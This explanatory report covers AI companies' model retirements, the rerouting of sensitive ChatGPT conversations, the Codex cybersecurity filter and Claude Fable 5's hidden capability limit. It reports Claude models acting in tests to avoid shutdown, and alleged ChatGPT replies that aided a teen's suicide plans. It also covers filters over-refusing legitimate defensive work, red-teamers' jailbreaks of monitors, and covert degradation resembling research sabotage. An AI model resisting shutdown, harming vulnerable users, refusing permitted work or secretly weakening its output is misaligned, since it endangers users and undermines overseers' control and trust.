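OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. On 28 May 2026 it announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Large organisations and schools can also switch on some older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In February, business and education customers got seven more weeks of GPT-4o in their custom chatbots, but ordinary subscribers got no extension.

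In May 2025, Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models. It shut them off two months later, which gave users time to prepare. Some still grieved, and on 2 August, before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model when retiring it and store a report of the interview alongside the weights. Anthropic's reasons include the drawbacks of retirement for users and researchers, possible risks to the models' welfare, and safety. In tests, some Claude models had acted to avoid being shut down, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, and a model may have less reason to do so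 if retirement does not mean permanent deletion.

Preserving a model's weights does not make it available to users. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* doubted this, arguing that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users and that a rarely used model would need little computing power. The commenter conceded that keeping old software working could add to the cost.

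Anthropic soon made an exception for Claude Opus 3, the first of its models to go through the full new process. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available, partly because it was so popular. The company has not promised to do the same for later models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, so people attached to one can plan for losing access.

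## ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations and the promise to adults

In September 2025, weeks after giving paying users GPT-4o back, OpenAI started sending their messages to a more cautious model when the messages seemed emotionally sensitive, whichever model the user had picked. Subscribers objected, but OpenAI kept the system. In October, however, Altman promised adults a less restrictive ChatGPT. OpenAI later loosened some restrictions, but the "adult mode" for erotica, which had drawn the most attention, still had no launch date in September 2026.

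### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, encouraged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame features of GPT-4o that they say OpenAI designed to make users dependent, including its memory of personal details, imitation of human empathy and tendency to agree. They asked for damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable people.

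The Raines also argue that OpenAI could already stop dangerous conversations, because it used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on this and similar cases while the facts come out in court.

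On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. The company admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

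OpenAI did not list rerouting among its plans in the post, but announced it a week later. The lawsuit probably sped up the measure, but it was not the only cause. Earlier in August, OpenAI had acknowledged GPT-4o's failures to recognise delusion and dependency, and it said in September that its work on distress was under way. It also had most of the technology for rerouting, because GPT-5 already switched between models automatically.

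### How the rerouting worked and how users found out

OpenAI announced the rerouting on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations, such as those in which it detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

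The system routed each message separately, so in a single conversation a user who had chosen GPT-4o might get a reply from it, then one from GPT-5, then another from GPT-4o.

Later that month, complaints spread on Reddit. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users could not turn the rerouting off and often could not tell when it had happened. Legally sensitive subjects seemed to trigger it as well as emotional ones. One user complained of "secret safety routers" and called the model menu "UI theater", meaning that the menu no longer controlled anything.

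In a social media reply quoted by Willison (2025) on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing the system and that it switched models temporarily, one message at a time. He added, "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." OpenAI had disclosed the policy in a blog post but did not announce each switch in the conversation, so users had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it. For subscribers who had not read the post, the system worked much like a hidden safeguard.

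A Change.org petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to keep GPT-4o available. Its organisers reported that replies labelled "4o" were coming from GPT-5, often after a single message. They said that when they asked OpenAI's support staff whether this was a bug, they were told it was expected behaviour. OpenAI had made a public announcement, contrary to the organisers' claim, but it gave acute distress as its example, and the switching they described was far more routine.

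The petition had 513 signatures at one count, while later petitions against GPT-4o's retirement gathered 20,000. It demanded "no forced routing" and "no hidden switches", which would have had very different effects on safety. OpenAI could have ended the hidden switches by labelling each rerouted reply, without reducing anyone's protection. Ending forced routing would have removed that protection from people who chose GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI itself considered worse at recognising delusion. Letting adults opt out could cause a similar problem, because someone in the grip of a delusion might be especially keen to do so.

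The users had a reasonable complaint beyond the money they had paid. A novelist writing about suicide is not in distress, and a grieving person may be sad without being in danger. Rerouting could also hurt some of the people it was meant to help. If Replika's users suffered because their companion suddenly seemed like someone else, a sudden change in how ChatGPT responds during an upsetting conversation might be painful too, although nobody has measured this for ChatGPT.

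OpenAI kept the rerouting and listed it in October among its safety improvements. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which made the petition's main demand impossible to meet.

### OpenAI's figures for October 2025

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated how common such conversations were and how much ChatGPT's answers had improved. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. OpenAI counted an answer as undesired if it did not fully meet the company's own guidelines.

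| OpenAI's estimates | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o on difficult test conversations, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers meeting the guidelines in an automated test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
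| The same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes hints of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 0.07% would be about 630,000 people a week and 0.15% about 1.35 million. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total number of people is lower than the sum of these figures.

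The measures of improvement differ widely. In August OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor answers, the combined fall would be about 74%, but the clinicians found a fall of only 39% for psychosis and mania. They judged test conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were hard, whereas the 65% comes from real use. The 39% figure is probably the better guide to how the model handles a dangerous conversation, but it is uncertain because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

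The clinicians' comparison is also the closest thing to a test of rerouting, since it compares GPT-4o with a model that might take over from it. A 39% to 52% fall in poor answers would be a large benefit, though many rerouted users would still get one. The benefit may have been smaller in September, before the update, because the August version of GPT-5 met the guidelines in only 27% of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania. However, Turley said that the router used models designed to take extra care, and these may have done better.

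None of these figures measure how often people got a more cautious answer they did not need. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false positives. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 1 flag in 23 would be right. OpenAI's router may be much more accurate, but the rarity of these messages helps explain how a system aimed at a tiny minority could annoy so many people who felt well.

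### The promise to adults

Altman had taken up their complaint on 14 October, two weeks before OpenAI published the figures. He wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he promised more control over ChatGPT's personality within weeks and erotica for verified adults in December.

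OpenAI's figures support his point that the caution was for a small share of users. Even if the three groups in the table did not overlap, they would make up only 0.37% of users in a given week. But with 900 million users, that would be about 3.3 million people, and a bad answer can lead to a death. His claim to have mitigated the problem was fair if he meant that the answers had improved a lot. But the October model still failed to meet OpenAI's guidelines in 8% or 9% of the hard test conversations about psychosis and suicide, and the public had no figures to check his claim against when he made it.

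*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes OpenAI as "vacillating" on safety during these months. In August the company made GPT-5 warmer after users called it emotionless, and later that month the Raines blamed the same kind of warmth for their son's death. OpenAI responded by deciding to treat adults and teenagers differently, which required it to know which users were adults.

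### Telling adults from teenagers

OpenAI had announced this plan on 16 September, before the anger over rerouting. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that some of OpenAI's principles conflicted. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and was developing a system to estimate a user's age.

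OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Stricter rules for the chatbot's behaviour were on by default. OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI went further and launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT, in which it tried to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). This version has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sexual content, and must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the launch proves OpenAI can remove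 harmful features and chooses to keep them for adults because they are profitable. Elgan has a point, but many adults had spent the previous year protesting against that kind of removal, and GPT-4o's users said they valued some of what Elgan calls harmful.

In the first major outside test of the teen version, in October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that some promised safeguards did not work. A week later eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as ways of making users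 dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Raines had made the same argument 14 months earlier.

### The adult mode

Altman had announced the erotica plan without warning his staff, and only hours after OpenAI introduced an advisory council on wellbeing. When the company briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that erotica would encourage emotional dependency and that minors would get around the age checks, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

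By then OpenAI had missed the December date. Altman's "code red" had moved teams onto the model's intelligence and personality, and the delay gave the company more time for age verification, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*. In early March it postponed the feature again, this time without a new date, saying it had work that mattered to more users. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

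The age checks were a serious obstacle. At times the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would let about 12 million through. A stricter threshold would catch more minors but also put more adults in the restricted version, reviving the complaint the adult mode was meant to address. Checking identity documents would be more accurate but would reduce users' privacy.

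The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes other problems. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out. Some investors doubted that such a small market was worth the damage to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

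Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotica. OpenAI had never withdrawn the principle, but adults had waited since October 2025 and received nothing.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, also faced lawsuits from families, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide. It took a much simpler approach than ChatGPT, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered that limit. They could still use more structured features, such as making stories and videos.

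Young users protested, some because they were losing characters they had talked to for months. Character.AI apologised but kept the ban. It had given several weeks' notice, which Replika's users never got. Because it removed the whole activity, it did not have to decide which messages were sensitive. It still had to work out who was under 18, so a teenager its checks mistook for an adult could carry on as before.

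### What drove the loosening

The clearest effect of the complaints was on ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI cited user feedback when it promised to make GPT-5 warmer, when it later promised fewer refusals and less preaching, and when it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's caveats.

The evidence that complaints produced the adult mode is weaker. Altman mentioned frustrated users when he announced it, but OpenAI was already planning to treat adults and teenagers differently before the rerouting protest. Competition is another possible explanation. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, points out that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots. Altman reportedly suggested inside the company that erotica would increase growth and revenue. In his October post, he denied that OpenAI was "usage-maxxing" by letting ChatGPT act like a friend, but that same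 month Turley set a goal of 5% more daily users in the "Code Orange" memo.

The adult mode depended on age checks, and errors in those checks helped to stop it. OpenAI was able to loosen the tone of its models partly because doing so didn't require knowing users' ages. When it first delayed the adult mode, the company moved people from that project to other work, including ChatGPT's personality, which suggests that it took the demand for a change in tone more seriously.

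Better detection might let OpenAI be cautious while annoying fewer users. In 2026 the company described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. In its internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. If that holds outside the company, most people would have no reason to ask OpenAI to remove the safeguard.

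## OpenAI's Codex in 2026: coders moved to a weaker model by a security filter

In February 2026 OpenAI began moving some users of Codex, its coding agent, from the new GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 when a filter flagged them for suspected dangerous cybersecurity work. The company had published the policy but did not tell users when it applied to them, as with its handling of emotional conversations in ChatGPT five months earlier. After users complained, OpenAI kept the filter but added notices and let vetted users keep fuller access.

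### What the High rating required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, either by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this category.

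OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that a model must pass before OpenAI will consider it High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all. In the most realistic test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But those networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab.

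Under the framework, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2026) called the launch controls unusually tight. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access for developers.

### How the filter flagged requests and accounts

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as those for help stealing passwords. "Dual use" requests are harder to handle because defenders and attackers need the same techniques, so OpenAI added a two-stage monitor for them. A fast classifier checked whether an exchange concerned cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of such material. A second, more careful model then decided whether the exchange was harmful or high-risk.

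OpenAI could send a flagged request to a less capable model. The flag could also count toward a running record that OpenAI kept of each account's risk. People who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep the advanced capabilities, and the company could suspend an account in the most worrying cases.

OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as little as possible, even though this meant more false positives. It tested the second stage on difficult examples that security experts had labelled.

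| Second-stage monitor, difficult test cases | Users' prompts | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous items that it caught | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Flags that were right | 37.1% | 24.1% |

About five in eight flags on prompts were therefore wrong, as were three in four on replies. OpenAI had filled the test with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version, so these are not the error rates in ordinary use. Most everyday requests are easier to classify, but a much smaller share of them are dangerous, which tends to raise the share of flags that are wrong.

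The monitor also let dangerous material through. In one exercise, hired testers spent 2,151 hours looking for gaps and found 132 confirmed cases that the monitor should have blocked. In another, they found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a similar jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI could not have fixed both the missed cases and the false alarms by changing the monitor's threshold.

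The company expected to flag some valuable uses of the model, and described its action against whole accounts as "a relatively coarse-grained tool".

### Subscribers find GPT-5.2 in their logs

On 12 February, a subscriber on the Pro plan noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 had completed the request, then asked on Hacker News whether others had seen the same thing (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). According to a later comment, the switch to GPT-5.2 came back even after the user had verified their identity.

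Flagged subscribers received plain GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Plain GPT-5.2 lacked the extra coding training given to GPT-5.2-Codex, which itself scored well below GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. OpenAI's scores were 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, as the blogger thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

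In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted the company's response. OpenAI told affected people to verify their identity to regain the model, and said it planned to notify users in every version of Codex when it rerouted them. The quoted message doesn't include the number of affected users, so the scale of the problem is unclear. A bug also reportedly flagged some people by mistake, adding to the errors from a filter that OpenAI had deliberately set to flag too much.

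The user who posted the message accused OpenAI of taking the model back through "false triggers" and complained that "your choice is not really your choice". ChatGPT subscribers had made a similar complaint about their model menu in September. In another thread, *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user objected to having to submit government identification and a selfie video after paying $2,400 a year.

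The lack of notice was the easiest part of this to avoid. A programmer who does not know the model has changed may spend hours looking for a fault in the instructions or the code. OpenAI also loses useful reports, because people cannot report a false positive they never see. As with ChatGPT's rerouting, OpenAI could have labelled each switch and kept the filter, although a notice might help an attacker learn what triggers the filter.

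The notices had arrived by the end of April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a banner warning of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and a separate notice of rerouting. Vaughan, who blogs about Codex, also cited a user the filter had flagged while they were reworking the interface of their own software. OpenAI staff thanked the user and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

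### The Midas Project's opposite complaint

While subscribers were protesting the restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing it without enough safeguards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's argument that because the model was rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also required protections against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had not put these protections in place.

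OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these protections only when a highly capable model could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute measures. It reviewed its own staff's use of the model only afterward, and acknowledged that this would not be enough if the stricter requirement applied.

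Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous. The blogger thezvi agreed, and argued that if OpenAI cannot rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, it should assume the model has it. This is the most persuasive criticism, because OpenAI had reasoned that way about hacking when it imposed the filter on subscribers without proof that the model was dangerous. It then accepted weak evidence that the model was not autonomous enough to need the other protections.

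thezvi also saw a drawback in the law, which punishes a company for making strong commitments and being honest about missing them. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The two complaints were compatible. Subscribers objected to a filter on user requests, and the Midas Project wanted protection against the model acting without being asked. OpenAI could have loosened the filter while strengthening the other safeguards.

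### Trusted access and what it costs the user

OpenAI's main answer to people whose work set off the filter was Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI launched it on the same day as the model, before anyone had complained, and warned that developers might run into the safeguards while the company calibrated them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning an attack. The scheme therefore took account of who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply on behalf of a whole team.

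In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for a small group of defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* compares how each level of access handles a request for a program that demonstrates a published vulnerability. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 might see a message that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". A vetted user of GPT-5.5 got the program, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run it against a live website.

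OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August under the name Daybreak. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". The first tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders access to the general models without the filters around them. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was partly a response to complaints from security researchers about persistent refusals by GPT-5.5-Cyber.

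OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with the normal filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference on these requests because the model's own training still led it to refuse them. The results are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with the routine defensive work it is meant for, where the filter may be the main obstacle.

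The same announcement shows why OpenAI did not offer this to everyone. OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain more control of a machine. Attackers could exploit such flaws before defenders reported them and got them fixed. In February OpenAI had been unsure whether its model was dangerous, but by August it had much better evidence of the danger.

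The entry conditions have become stricter. According to OpenAI's help pages as of November 2026, an individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check, and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, and the scheme is closed to people in some regions. Individuals can apply only for Blue, because Red is for approved businesses and other organisations.

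The security key protects the public as well as the user, since a thief who took over a vetted account would get a less restricted model. But someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose their account permanently. Some people also lost Blue access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI apologised, but they had to apply again with no promise of getting it back.

In July, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that users reported waiting several weeks for approval. In August, Vaughan (2026) gave a typical time of several business days in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*. Both figures are one blogger's estimates, and OpenAI's help pages promise no particular time. Even a few days is too long for someone dealing with a break-in, so the scheme mostly helps people who know in advance that they will need it.

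### The filters on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

By June, OpenAI had removed GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 from subscribers' Codex plans. On OpenAI's developer forum, KenkoGeek (2026) called GPT-5.3-Codex "the best and most balanced model" and asked for it back.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed how Codex handled flagged requests. According to a June help page, Codex would tell the user that a request needed additional safety checks, which could take extra time. The user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. If the request failed the check, the user would see "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promised that Codex would not "silently switch models through this control", which addressed the February complaint.

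After the change, a false positive meant a delay for many users instead of a weaker answer, and OpenAI did not have to let more dangerous requests through. The checks could still be a nuisance, because after a large number of suspicious requests, OpenAI might temporarily check everything an account sent to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. A late-July version of OpenAI's page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* leaves out the explanation of these account-wide checks and the promise about silent switching. Users who read that version would know less about OpenAI's practice, though the omissions do not show that the practice changed.

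False positives continued. Vaughan's July post lists reports from security staff, system administrators and a developer working for a government, including one complaint that the GPT-5.6 filters had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive work. Vaughan found the problem still unsolved in August. These reports show which kinds of work the filter disrupts but not how often. OpenAI's November guidance for developers, *Cybersecurity checks*, says the company expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no figure. It also warns that OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation's access if the organisation has not given each user a separate identifier.

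Rerouting is also still in use. In November, OpenAI's list of messages that even approved users might see still included a notice that OpenAI had sent their request to a fallback model. Anthropic also adopted rerouting for cybersecurity requests in Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above High, and gives it only to Red organisations with separate approval. It has also limited what individuals can do with its newest general models.

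| Model, November 2026 | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An independent security researcher with Blue access therefore has to choose between the newest models with full safeguards and an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users.

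## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a hidden limit made visible

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. Most of its new safeguards sent risky requests to an older model and notified the user. But one hidden safeguard weakened Fable's answers to people who seemed to be building their own advanced AI models. After about a day and a half of protest, Anthropic agreed to make that safeguard visible but kept the restriction.

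### One model sold in two forms

In April Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend important software, because the model was skilled at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version followed less than three months later. Anthropic sold the new model in two forms with the same weights: Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5, which went to everyone else and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the training of rival models on Claude's answers).

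When one of these classifiers flagged a request in Claude's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. In its launch post, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. It also said it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal so it could release the model safely and quickly, and that for now most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus.

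The filters flagged some harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June, although Fable was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

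The effect on users depended on their work. On the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro, Fable scored 80.0% and Mythos 80.3%, according to Anthropic's full system card (2026). On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of attempts. Fable scored 84.3% on that test, compared with 88.0% for Mythos and 82.7% for Opus. Gaps of a few points could partly be luck, but the fallback rate was more than four times the average, which was under 5%.

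### The hidden safeguard

The launch post does not mention the safeguard that caused the protest. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The examples given were systems for pre-training a model, systems for spreading that training across many computers, and the design of specialised AI chips.

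Anthropic said the limit was meant to avoid speeding up AI development as a whole. Quoting its February risk report, it said it was concerned about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect developers who ignored the terms.

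The original wording survives in long quotations, including one by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It gave three examples of how the safeguard might weaken an answer:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity as it works, to push it towards or away from some kind of behaviour.
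- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which can change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

Fable itself still wrote the answer. The original card ruled out a silent switch to a less capable model, which is how *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the limit. Sessions weakened by the hidden safeguard therefore had no fallback, which made a claim in the launch post misleading. Anthropic said there that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, so affected users would have had good reason to think they were getting the full model.

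Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05% and credits Fortune. But Goldman's Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives 0.03%, as does the original card, so 0.05% is probably a copying error. Noqta also blames the hidden safeguard for fallbacks triggered by the words "Hello" and "cancer", but that safeguard did not cause fallbacks, so these must have come from the visible filters.

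An average across all traffic doesn't show how often the affected organisations received weakened answers. If they produced 1% of Claude's traffic and received all of the weakened answers, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 3% of their requests. If they produced 0.1% of the traffic, the share would have been 30%. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes a similar point about the visible filters, arguing that a tiny share of use can include AI labs, chip designers and other customers who need the most advanced abilities.

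### Deception, harm to research and self-interest

Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, even if they annoyed people. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". He could no longer trust it in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, and Anthropic adopted nearly the same design the next day.

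Lambert's use of "misaligned" was pointed, because one of the risks the system card assesses is that a misaligned Claude might secretly undermine research at other AI companies. The card therefore shows Anthropic both testing for this behaviour and deliberately producing something close to it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, also points out this tension. The limit differs from sabotage by the model in an important way, since Anthropic chose it and disclosed that it existed. But a customer who received bad training code would have found it hard to tell whether the cause was the limit, an ordinary mistake or real sabotage by the model.

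The secrecy could also have damaged research unrelated to building a rival to Claude. Critics worried about the effect on academics who benchmark models or study AI in the public interest, according to Understanding AI. For example, a team measuring how well Fable could carry out AI research might have unknowingly published a score that the safeguard had lowered. Such measurements matter for safety because governments and companies use them to judge how fast AI could improve itself.

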